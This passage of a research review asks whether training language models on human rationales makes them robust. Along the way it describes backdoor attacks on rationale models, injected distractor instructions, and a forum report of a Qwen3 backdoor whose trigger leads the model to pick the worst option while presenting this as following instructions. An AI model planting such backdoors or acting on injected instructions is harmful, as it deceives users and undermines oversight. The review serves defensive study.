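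These robustness results measure the value of the highlighted words, not the effect of rationale supervision, because none of the models was trained to match the highlights. Kaushik and colleagues also point out that it is less clear how to train a deep network with highlights than with edited examples, which can simply be added to the training set.

### When an explanation adds information

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes two ways an explanation can help. It can supply facts missing from both the input and the model's existing knowledge, or it can narrow down which rule the model should learn. If the model already has the facts and can learn the rule from the labels, the explanation is redundant.

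Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that maximise p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ), where X is the inputs, Y is the labels and p(θ) expresses which weights are plausible before the model sees the data. An explanation can enter this formula in three places:

- As a target, it becomes part of Y. Self-rationalization does this.
- As an input, it becomes part of what the model reads before predicting.
- As a prior, it changes p(θ). Penalties on attention or gradients work this way.

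Hase and Bansal tested explanations as inputs on an artificial task, where they controlled what the labels could reveal. One example is a sequence of 20 numbers that begins with 962 and 1. The other 18 include two 80s, one 40, two 27s and seven 17s. The label follows in three steps:

1. The first number, 962, stands for a rule about four other numbers: 80, 40, 17 and 27.
2. The second number, 1, means that the model should compare the 80s with the 40s. A 2 would mean comparing the 17s with the 27s.
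3. The sequence contains more 80s than 40s, so the label is 1.

The explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The training set had 5,000 sequences covering 500 rules. At test time, a retrieval model searched the training set for explanations of similar sequences and added them to the input of RoBERTa-base. The retrieval model never used a sequence's own explanation, which in real datasets can reveal the label.

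RoBERTa got about 62% right without explanations and over 98% with them. Training on ten times as many labelled sequences without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%. But when the data contained just a few rules with many examples of each, RoBERTa did as well without explanations as with them, because it could infer the rules.

To help much, the explanations also had to apply to other examples. When every training sequence had its own rule and the test used new ones, retrieval raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, or 7.6 if similar rule numbers stood for similar rules. Human highlights have the same problem, which may be why Katakkar and colleagues' NLI highlights helped so little.

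These results all concern ordinary accuracy, and Hase and Bansal's test of spurious features was much less encouraging. They trained RoBERTa on sequences in which the irrelevant pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the relevant pair, then tested it on sequences where the two pairs agreed only half the time. Accuracy was about 75%, even though the model always received the right explanation. Shortening the explanation to just the two numbers to compare made no difference. Hase and Bansal think RoBERTa answered 1 whenever either comparison pointed to 1, a strategy that would score exactly 75%.

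When a cue perfectly predicts the label, training on labels alone doesn't favor the correct interpretation of the explanation, because either comparison fits every training example. A loss on the explanation itself does favor it, which may be why GPT-3 benefited from learning to write explanations when Ludan and colleagues planted a perfect cue. But RoBERTa failed even without the cue when the explanation listed only the right pair of numbers. The pair appeared at the end of a list of other numbers, with no indication that the model should count them.

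Retrieving explanations did not improve accuracy on real data. Hase and Bansal tested this on e-SNLI and two datasets about relations between people or things, though the two relation datasets had only 203 and 169 explanations.

### Are the marked words enough?

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) measured sufficiency by training BERT on full texts, then deleting the words humans had not marked from the test examples. They also trained select-then-predict models on the human marks, first with a standard loss and then with several changes to it. All the figures are for ordinary accuracy.

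| Dataset | BERT: full text | BERT: marked words only | Select-then-predict: standard loss | Select-then-predict: best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Deleting the unmarked words leaves broken sentences unlike anything in BERT's training data, so this test probably underestimates sufficiency. Adding shortened texts to the training data avoids that problem, but the model can then learn to infer the label from which words annotators marked. On e-SNLI, this raised accuracy to nearly 100%, probably because annotators followed different marking instructions for each label.

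On MultiRC, BERT was more accurate overall when it read only the marked words than when it read the full text, but it did worse on some examples. It answered 26% of examples wrongly from the marked words, and it had answered 27% of those correctly from the full text. Deleting the unmarked words therefore changed about 7 answers in every 100 from right to wrong and about 13 from wrong to right.

Leaving out evidence did more harm than including extra text. On MultiRC, BERT lost its advantage when Carton and colleagues removed about 40% of the marked words, while adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much smaller effect. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the selection helped only if it included over 90% of the marked words.

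The standard loss penalizes leaving out a word that annotators marked as heavily as including one they didn't. The loss for the best MultiRC model penalized omissions five times as heavily. With this weighting, a word gets a selection probability of 0.5 if annotators would mark one in six words like it, instead of one in two. The model also selected whole sentences, and it tagged the unselected text as less important instead of hiding it.

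These changes raised accuracy over ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC and 1.3 on FEVER. The 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. Each result comes from the best of 36 or 72 variants, which favours the new models. All three of the best variants used tags, so their predictors could read the whole input. This gives up the protection against inserted text that a select-then-predict model is meant to provide. A rationalizer that tends to include too much would also let more attacks through. Carton and colleagues didn't test robustness, but these changes could easily reduce accuracy under attack.

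They also tried supervising the rationalizer only on sufficient rationales, those from which the predictor got the right answer. This made almost no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on FEVER and 1.3 on e-SNLI, perhaps because there was less training data.

### Does sufficiency predict the benefit?

Kamp and colleagues measure sufficiency as a change in confidence:

sufficiency score = p(label | full text) − p(label | marked words)

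If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 for a whole review and 0.95 for the marked words, the score is −0.25. A low score means the model predicts well from the marked words alone. Kamp and colleagues expected datasets with low scores to benefit most from attention regularization.

Attention regularization was tested on BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with between 110 and 160 million parameters, using 14 versions of tasks such as detecting arguments, hate speech or names. It raised average F1 in 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 8 for ModernBERT, 7 for Pythia and 6 for GPT-Neo. That is 27 of 56 cases, about what one would expect if it had no overall effect. Most of BERT's gains were consistent across three runs, but none of GPT-Neo's were.

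Across datasets, the correlation between the sufficiency score and the gain was −0.49 for BERT, which is in the expected direction. But it was based on only six data points and was far from significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed little or no correlation.

For individual texts, high scores tended to go with correct answers, the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues had expected. They conclude that the score reflects how the marked words interact with the surrounding text. But if the score uses the correct label, as in their example, the formula itself produces some of the pattern. A score of 0.8 requires the model to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, so it answers correctly.

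Sufficiency is an especially doubtful measure of a rationale's quality when a model relies on spurious cues. If the model has learned to classify reviews by their punctuation, testing it on the rationale alone, without that punctuation, will lower its confidence and make even a good rationale look insufficient. Keeping only the rationales that score as sufficient could discard the ones that conflict with the cue, which are the most useful for correcting the model's reliance on it.

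The only test of robustness in this comparison used arguments about unfamiliar topics. With attention regularization, BERT's F1 was 14% higher than with ordinary training on unfamiliar topics and 1% higher on familiar ones. None of the other models improved on unfamiliar topics. Because the baseline was ordinary training, the result doesn't show whether training BERT to attend to random words would have helped as much.

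### What annotators leave out

Annotators often disagree about which words to mark. For hate speech, Kamp and colleagues compared rationales containing every word that at least one annotator marked with rationales containing only the words that all of them marked. The broader rationales were more sufficient for all four models and mostly led to larger gains from attention regularization. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that missing evidence is worse than extra words. Broader rationales could also include more spurious cues, which a test of ordinary F1 wouldn't detect.

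Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that some of this variation comes from the instructions. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to mark the most important words that would tell someone to see a film or avoid it, while another team asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. Under the first instruction, an unmarked word may still be a good reason that the annotator thought less important. A loss that sets every unmarked word to 0 treats that word the same as a spurious cue.

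Even careful annotators can't always explain their judgements. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why. People leave out background knowledge and steps of reasoning that seem obvious to them. They can also be wrong about their own reasons. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. If a spurious cue influenced an annotator's label, the annotator is therefore unlikely to mention it.

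Written explanations have similar gaps. One e-SNLI premise describes bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is "The bikers are on a stone road." The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition, which has nothing to do with why the hypothesis follows. Tan argues from psychology and doesn't measure how much such gaps affect a trained model.

### When a necessary sentence goes unmarked

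Carton and colleagues found an example in FEVER where the human rationale leaves out evidence that the claim is false. The claim is "Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros Pictures." According to the article, Legendary agreed in 2005 to produce films with Warner Bros, and it has been a subsidiary of the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group since 2016. The rationale omits the sentence about Wanda Group.

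Suppose a select-then-predict model trains on this example with a loss that penalizes selecting unmarked text:

1. The rationalizer gives each word of the Wanda sentence a selection probability of 0.9. Since the words are unmarked, each adds 2.30 to the unweighted loss. At a probability of 0.1, each would add only 0.11.
2. Training therefore pushes the rationalizer to leave out the sentence that best shows the claim is false.
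3. The predictor no longer receives that sentence, but the label loss still rewards it for answering "refuted". It has to find something else in the text that goes with this label, and what it finds may be a spurious cue.

The supervised model in Chen and colleagues' experiment would avoid the second step, because its loss doesn't penalize selecting unmarked sentences. But Carton and colleagues' best model did select the sentence and still answered "supported". To reach the right answer, a reader also has to know that a subsidiary of one conglomerate doesn't normally belong to an unrelated company. Annotators couldn't have highlighted that, because the article doesn't say it.

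## Does imitating human justifications create new vulnerabilities?

Training on human rationales introduces at least one new weakness. Annotators tend to explain a given label in the same few phrases, so a model can learn which phrases go with which label without learning the reasoning. The other known weaknesses don't clearly depend on human rationales. For example, an attacker can change which words a select-then-predict model highlights without changing its answer, whether or not the model was trained on human highlights. There is little published evidence that training on human highlights makes this weakness worse.

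### What an attacker could change

Suppose a beer review praises the drink's "inviting copper color", and a model correctly rates the review's view of its appearance as positive. An attack could do three kinds of damage:

- It could change the answer, so that the model says "negative".
- It could change the explanation but not the answer. The model still says "positive" but highlights a string of nonsense words as the reason.
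- It could produce a wrong answer with a convincing justification. The model says "negative" and gives a reason that a reader would accept.

The experiments with inserted sentences measured whether the models' answers changed. Training on human rationales made rationalizers select the inserted sentences more often, probably because those sentences resemble evidence, but accuracy under attack stayed about the same. A changed explanation still matters when someone uses it to decide whether to trust the answer. A convincing justification for a wrong answer is more dangerous because it gives that person no reason to look further.

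### Changing the rationale but not the answer

*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* describes attacks on five select-then-predict designs: RNP, VIB, SPECTRA, FR and DR. RNP is the original design, by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola. FR and DR are variants of RNP. FR shares one encoder between the rationalizer and the predictor, and DR adjusts the rationalizer's learning rate during training. The researchers trained every design on each of five datasets (FEVER, MultiRC and reviews of films, beers and hotels), with BERT and with a GRU, and with and without human marks. They ran two attacks on each model, for a total of 200 tests.

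Each attack inserts the same 25 tokens into every text in a dataset and is meant to leave the model's answer unchanged. One is meant to shift the model's selection away from the words it chose before, and the other to make it select only the inserted words. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full access to the trained model, and they counted the answers as generally unchanged if accuracy moved by no more than 5%.

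They measured the damage in several ways, including AR (the share of inserted text that the model selects) and GR (agreement with human marks). They call GR an F1 score, but the formula they print is stricter:

GR = |z ∩ z*| / |z ∪ z*|

If annotators marked two sentences and the model selected four, including both marked ones, this formula gives 0.5, while Chen and colleagues' version gives 0.67. They also call another measure F1, but it is the share of the words the model selected before the attack that it still selects afterward. A model that still selected all those words but also selected 25 nonsense tokens would get a perfect score.

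The researchers used SPECTRA on beer reviews to compare their attack with Chen and colleagues' hand-written sentences, such as "The tea looks horrible". All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Attack on the explanation | Hand-written sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7 → 91.1 | 91.1 → 76.9 |
| Agreement with human marks (GR) | 38.6 → 26.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 |
| Inserted text selected (AR) | 51.1 | 14.9 |
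| Earlier selection kept | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Earlier selection kept, human-marked words only | 83.1 | 90.7 |

The attack on the explanation filled the rationale with meaningless words while barely affecting accuracy. But SPECTRA still selected 83% of the human-marked words it had selected before, so most of what it dropped was text that annotators hadn't marked as evidence.

The hand-written sentence did the opposite, lowering accuracy by 14 points while barely changing the rationale. However, the rationale measures cover only reviews where the answer stayed the same, so they leave out the successful attacks, where the rationale probably changed most.

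Training RNP on altered texts like those Li and colleagues had used to make answers more robust left its rationales about as easy to change as before. On film reviews, the GRU version's rationales became easier to change.

### Do human marks make the rationale easier to change?

The researchers claim in their introduction that training on human marks makes explanations more susceptible to attack, but in their conclusion they claim only that it does not significantly improve robustness. The weaker claim is safer because they present the comparison as a chart and give neither the figures nor a significance test in the text.

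According to the researchers' description, models trained on human marks selected more inserted and meaningless words under attack, and their agreement with annotators fell. But these models started with higher agreement, so they could lose more points. Suppose the agreement of a model trained without marks falls from 20 to 14, and that of a model trained with them falls from 40 to 30. The second model loses more points (10 against 6) but a smaller share of its score (25% against 30%), and its rationale under attack still agrees far more with the annotators. The researchers consider the share lost when they compare BERT with GRUs, and find that BERT lost more points but a smaller share. They don't discuss this for human marks.

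They also report that human marks widened the gap between how well models kept the human-marked words and how well they kept the other words they had selected. More of the change therefore affected words that didn't matter, so it is hard to describe the result simply as greater susceptibility.

The researchers suggest that training on human marks helps attackers by making the model's gradients more informative. If so, the added vulnerability would mainly benefit attackers who can see inside the model. Inserted words chosen for one model also worked on others, though somewhat less well. The researchers don't say whether human marks affected how well the words worked on other models.

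The training loss may also contribute. Like the loss for Chen and colleagues' VIB-sup, it doesn't directly penalize selecting unmarked words, so it doesn't directly train the rationalizer to reject nonsense. A loss with such a penalty might do better, but the researchers didn't test one.

Attacks on explanations also work on models that never learned from human rationales. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) covers attacks on models for images, tables and text. Some target Grad-CAM, a method applied after training to explain an image classifier's predictions.

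### Backdoors in select-then-predict models

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. Kong and colleagues tested backdoors in select-then-predict models on the same five datasets. They assumed the attacker controlled the training process, as a developer would when publishing a compromised model for others to download.

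They claim that conventional backdoors fail on these models because the rationalizer filters out the triggers. The table gives the percentage of trigger-containing inputs that GRU models without any added defence assigned to the attacker's chosen label. Each trigger was either a few words or a whole sentence.

| Model | FEVER: words | FEVER: sentence | MultiRC: words | MultiRC: sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
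| Clean, no backdoor | 7.6 | 26.9 | 64.2 | 75.0 |
| Conventional backdoor (BadNet) | 47.1 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| Conventional backdoor (Cbat) | 61.2 | 61.8 | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| Backdoor designed for these models | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The conventional backdoors often worked, so it is too strong to say that they "fail". But their high success rates on MultiRC overstate their effect, because clean models already gave the attacker's label to 64% or 75% of the inputs. The backdoors raised those rates by only 13 to 25 percentage points, compared with 25 to 54 on FEVER.

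Kong and colleagues did not plant the same backdoors in an ordinary full-context classifier, so their results don't show how much protection comes from selecting text first.

They also don't show whether human rationales make backdoors easier to plant. The tailored attack falsifies rationales as well as labels, and its training loss includes a term for matching the rationales. Kong and colleagues trained models with and without this term. They report that it raised agreement with human marks by up to 3.3 points, but not how it affected the attack's success.

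In principle, an attacker could falsify the rationales in a dataset as well as the other data. This risk exists whether or not humans wrote the rationales. It may add little danger when the attacker controls the whole training process, since they already have many ways to compromise the model.

### Contradictory explanations

Models that write explanations can contradict themselves. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for contradictions in a model trained on e-SNLI. The model is a pipeline of older recurrent networks, with a classifier that reads only the explanation.

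In one example, the premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted "entailment" and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted "contradiction" and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search went as follows:

1. Take the model's explanation for a test pair and turn it into statements that conflict with it, for instance by deleting "not".
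2. Use a second model, trained to work backwards from explanations, to write a new hypothesis for the same premise that might produce one of those statements.
3. Give the premise and the new hypothesis to the original model.
4. Count a contradiction only if its explanation matches one of the conflicting statements word for word.

The search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test pairs, and 540 of them were distinct. The researchers read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses to be realistic. Applied to all 540, that rate gives about 443 contradictions, or 4.5% of the starting pairs. A broader search would probably find more, because this one used simple rules and required exact matches. But the figure doesn't show how often contradictions occur in ordinary use. The researchers also looked for them by hand three times and found none.

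*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu's thesis, points out that two contradictory explanations can both be faithful, meaning that each accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The model may really have treated snowboarding as an outdoor activity in one case and not in the other. The explanations would then have revealed a fault in the model's decisions.

This experiment doesn't show that human rationales caused the contradictions, because Camburu and colleagues tested one model and didn't compare it with one trained on machine-written explanations. A classifier that outputs only labels could make the same mistake about the snowboarder, with no explanation to reveal it.

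### Stock phrases as a shortcut

The search relied partly on the repetitive wording of e-SNLI's human explanations. Camburu and colleagues found that annotators often used a particular pattern for each label:

| Label | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "X implies Y" |
| Neutral | "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" |
| Contradiction | "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" |

The model's own explanations were similarly predictable. The researchers had to discard only 2.6% of the test pairs because the explanation contained no negation and matched none of the patterns on their list.

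These patterns can become spurious cues. Suppose the premise is "A man is napping" and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping." A model that has learned the wording but not the reasoning could go wrong as follows:

1. It notices "sleeping", a word that usually appears in contradictions in SNLI.
2. It begins the usual wording for a contradiction and fills the gaps with verbs from the two sentences: "One cannot nap and sleep simultaneously."
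3. The classifier recognizes the wording and outputs "contradiction", although the explanation is absurd.

Training on explanations may not do much to stop a model from guessing labels from cues. The explanation "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" follows the pattern "One cannot X and Y simultaneously", which supplies four of its six words. A model that has guessed the label from a cue can predict those four words without knowing why the label is correct, and it can often copy the other two from the input.

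In Camburu and colleagues' 2018 experiment, models could rarely produce a correct explanation from spurious cues alone, but those cues may be enough to produce most of its wording. This possibility weakens the case that free-text rationales make models robust.

It is less clear how much models rely on the patterns. The classifier in the pipeline predicted 96.8% of labels correctly from explanations, but it could have done this by understanding them or by recognizing their wording. Testing it on explanations whose wording and content point to different labels could separate the two. Camburu and colleagues generated statements like this, such as "Eat implies sleep", but they used them to search for contradictions and don't report how the classifier labelled them.

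Ludan and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation's content matters more than its wording, at least for GPT-3. Explanations swapped between NLI examples with the same label kept that label's typical wording but provided only a small part of the benefit of correctly matched explanations.

Of the weaknesses discussed here, this one comes most directly from the human rationales, but it doesn't depend on humans writing them. Camburu and colleagues attribute the repetition to the NLI task and the SNLI dataset, since the annotators weren't required to use these patterns. Machine-written explanations would create the same shortcut if they always used the same wording for a label, and more varied human explanations would weaken it.

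Select-then-predict models can develop a similar shortcut without any human marks. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* warns that the selection process can create a false link between the selected text and the label, even in a clean dataset. For example, if the rationalizer selected commas mainly from negative reviews, the predictor could learn to treat a comma as a sign of a negative review.

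### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

The contradictory explanations were fluent but often not convincing. Few readers would accept the model's claims that snowboarding doesn't happen outside or that "Two women and a man are three women". These examples show that a model can justify a wrong answer, but not that people would believe the justification.

An attacker can hide an attack by making the model's explanation look normal. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrated a backdoor that controls both the prediction and the explanation, and it worked against several kinds of explanation method. These methods analyse an already trained network, so the weakness doesn't require human rationales. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai et al. (2026) found that backdoors also work on concept bottleneck models, another design meant to be interpretable.

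Human rationales could still make the problem worse by teaching a model what people find persuasive. A model trained to imitate these rationales learns to produce text that looks like a good reason, even when it reached its answer another way. None of these experiments measured this effect. To measure it, researchers would have to show people wrong answers from models trained with and without human rationales and count how many they accept.

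### Can a visible explanation reveal an attack?

In a select-then-predict model, inserted text can affect the answer only if the rationalizer selects it or if it changes which other words the rationalizer selects. Someone who reads the selected words therefore has a better chance of noticing the attack than someone who sees only a label.

The beer reviews show the limits of this argument. The attack that left the answer unchanged was more visible, because about half of its nonsense text appeared in the rationale. The hand-written sentence changed many more answers, but only 15% of its text appeared in the rationale on reviews where the answer stayed the same. A rationale that included "horrible" but not "tea" would also look to a reader like a good reason for a negative rating.

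Checking explanations on ordinary inputs wouldn't reliably expose a backdoor either, so a reviewer would have to see an input that contained the trigger. On clean FEVER passages, the model with Kong and colleagues' tailored word-level backdoor scored 42.2 for agreement with human marks, compared with 42.3 for the clean model.

A model's written reasoning can reveal a backdoor's trigger. An undated forum post, *backdoor awareness and misaligned personas in reasoning*, describes backdoors planted in Qwen3, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. When the trigger word "heyyy" appeared, the model wrote that the word meant the user wanted the worst possible option, which would show any reader both the trigger and its effect. But the model also presented the bad choice as following instructions, which could reassure a less careful reader. The evidence is preliminary, and it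 concerns a sabotaged reasoning model, not one trained to imitate human rationales. Written reasoning can also give attackers new opportunities, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoors that exploit it.

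## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

Training a language model to write out its reasoning can make it much harder to mislead with inserted instructions. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters this way. The models resisted 91.5% of the instructions inserted into a user's message, compared with 53.5% when trained on the answers alone. But GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning used for training, so the result is only indirect evidence about human rationales. None of the recent experiments described here trains a current frontier model on human rationales and then tests it with misleading text.

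### What has changed since the early experiments

Most of the early experiments used models with under a billion parameters. Learning to write explanations often lowered accuracy, but this may not hold for large models, since the larger models in a family usually gained more or lost less. Rationales could also help large models less if those models already ignore more spurious cues.

Language models now write much of the reasoning that developers train on. Developers often keep a model-written solution only if its final answer is correct, but a solution that reaches the right answer through a spurious cue also passes that check. But a model can also write out steps that people omit as obvious, which may fill some of the gaps Tan found in human explanations.

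In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own reasoning and answer, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model has no human text to imitate, so the stock phrases of e-SNLI's annotators can't become a shortcut. But a reward for the answer contains no more information than a label does, so it can't teach the model to ignore a cue that always predicts the right answer.

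These changes mostly affect the conclusions about free-text rationales. The recent experiments don't test whether marking passages or steering attention would work differently in large models.

### When rationales lower accuracy

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets for tasks including mathematics, commonsense questions, sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and NLI. They had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 20,000 training examples from each dataset and kept only the rationales that led to the correct answer. They trained one copy of the model to write the rationale and then the answer, and another to write only the answer.

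Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, though some of the losses were tiny, such as 0.2 points on a set of product reviews. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, and trying other training settings reduced that loss to 4.7 points. Rationales helped most in mathematics, where accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four datasets, and they also helped on two sets of science exam questions.

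Zhu and colleagues checked whether the extra text itself caused the harm by replacing the rationales with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. On the three datasets they tested, accuracy returned to the level of the model trained on answers alone, so the content of the rationales must have been the problem.

They then read 100 cases in which the model with rationales was wrong and the one without them was right. In 75 cases the reasoning was illogical or missed the point, and in 23 it only repeated the question. In the other 2, the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. Bad explanations may have led Ludan and colleagues' smallest models to wrong answers in the same way.

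Some of these errors may come more from a dataset's conventions than from poor reasoning. For the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?", the model reasoned that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the official label is "human being". A model can learn such a convention from labels, but not by reasoning about the question.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that rationales help more on harder tasks. They fit a line that predicts the change in accuracy from the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone:

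change = 0.8031 × accuracy + 0.6730

As printed, this formula predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every dataset, so the first term should almost certainly be negative. With that correction, the formula predicts that rationales stop helping once the answers-only model reaches about 84%. The fit also exaggerates the role of difficulty, because the answers-only score appears on both sides of the equation. If that score is low by chance, the task looks harder and the gain looks larger.

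The losses also appeared with other models, including LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen-7B, and with rationales written by LLaMA-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini. None of the rationales came from people, so the experiment can't show whether human-written ones would have caused smaller losses.

### Reliability as calibration

By "reliability", Zhu and colleagues mean calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They had the model answer each question ten times, took the most common answer and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

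ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is a group of answers and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The first group is 15 points overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Training with rationales gave a lower ECE than training on answers alone for 12 of the 18 datasets. The largest improvements were in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.581 to 0.037.

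Much of that improvement comes from higher accuracy. When a model is overconfident, its ECE is roughly its confidence minus its accuracy, so getting more answers right lowers the ECE even if confidence stays the same. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 50.9 points, while ECE fell by 54.4. Across the datasets, the two changes had a correlation of 0.97.

A model can be reliable in this sense and still be vulnerable to attack. If inserted text cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 40% and its confidence fell by the same amount, the model would get 60% of the attacked questions wrong but could still have an ECE of 0. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure calibration or accuracy under attack.

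### Human-written and model-written reasoning

Models often learn more from reasoning written by another model than from reasoning written by people. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned models on competition mathematics problems with either human solutions or solutions from Gemma-2-27B, a larger model. With the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B reached 17% accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B reached 19%. Both reached 23% with the model-written solutions. Before fine-tuning, the two models had already scored 17% and 19% when given four solved examples in the prompt, so training on the human solutions did no better than prompting.

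Gemma-2-2B also did better when trained on model-written solutions with wrong final answers than on correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to wording, since model-written text is closer to what the trained model would write. Results also improved when a language model paraphrased the human solutions, which supports this explanation. They also point out that a solution with a wrong answer often contains many correct steps.

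In medicine, *Reason2Decide* (2025) compared rationales written by nurses, rationales written by a language model, and an edited version. F1 varied by only 1.08 points across these sources. But every model had first trained on machine-written rationales, and the sources differed only in the second stage of training. The experiment also used only 12% of the dataset.

These two comparisons test human rationales directly, but they measure only ordinary accuracy. Neither added misleading text to the inputs. A human explanation could be harder for a model to learn from and still be better at keeping it from relying on a spurious cue, because the annotator didn't learn the task from the same labels, which correlate with the cue. Ludan and colleagues' test with GPT-3 is still the closest check on this, and in that test model-written explanations provided most of the benefit of human ones.

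### Irrelevant sentences and competing tasks

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model writes out its reasoning. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school mathematics problems in Bangla, adding two irrelevant statements lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. Both models used the irrelevant details in their reasoning, which often led to a wrong answer.

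Training can help models handle irrelevant context. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes mathematics problems built from a graph of connected quantities. A program chooses the path that leads to the answer, then adds quantities outside that path, which leave the correct solution unchanged. Continued pretraining made models considerably more robust to these additions, and a further method improved robustness by up to 6.29% on problems outside the training distribution.

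*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models attend far more to distracting text when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, so training models to attend less to such text might not prevent them. Ferreira and colleagues also found that shifting a model's attention can leave its reliance on the words almost unchanged.

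*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a more hostile distraction, an unrelated task inserted into the prompt with an instruction to work on it. The table gives accuracy in percent on general knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux) and mathematics problems (MATH-500). "Plain instruction" is the average for four simpler attacks without a reasoning task.

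| Model | Knowledge: clean | Arithmetic task | Logic puzzle | Plain instruction | Mathematics: clean | Arithmetic task | Logic puzzle | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 88.9 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 96.1 | 2.2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 49.4 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
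| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 16.8 | 8.6 | 15.3 | 93.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | under 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 94.4 | 21.6 | 13.0 | 9.2 |

Plain instructions did about as much damage to most of the models as text containing a puzzle. The main problem therefore seems to be that the models obey inserted text of either kind, rather than the weakness in the reasoning process that Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe. This would also explain why DeepSeek-Llama-8B held up better than the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It scored only 56.4% on an ordinary test of following instructions, against 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1, so it may also be worse at following an attacker's instructions.

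The researchers also report that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can make models easier to distract, and that training on artificial attacks improved robustness by over 50 points on difficult cases. All the models in the table date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Learning to reason about inserted instructions

The experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closest to comparing training on rationales with training on answers alone under inserted text. They used GPT-4.1 to write instructions that conflict with the system prompt, the developer's standing orders to the model, and inserted them into the user's message, into accompanying data or into both. GPT-4.1 also wrote reasoning for each example, in three steps:

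1. List every instruction in the input without judging it.
2. Decide for each one whether it violates the system prompt, and explain why.
3. Decide which instructions to follow and which to reject.

The models learned to write this reasoning before responding. The training set also included harmless inputs so the models wouldn't learn to reject everything. The table shows the percentage of attacks the models resisted, averaged over the four models.

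| Attack | No added training | Answers only | Reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task instruction in the user's message | 10.3 | 53.5 | 91.5 |
| Off-task instruction in other text | 12.4 | 60.1 | 93.4 |
| Request for private information | 50.8 | 82.3 | 98.0 |
| Request for harmful content | 56.4 | 83.5 | 90.9 |

Training on attacked examples without reasoning accounted for more than half of the improvement in every row of the table. Attacked examples also provided most of the gain in the 2022 experiments with AddSent. Reasoning helped most against attacks that lead gradually from the surrounding topic to the inserted instruction. When these attacks appeared in text other than the user's message, the models resisted 87.7% of them with reasoning and 15.1% without it.

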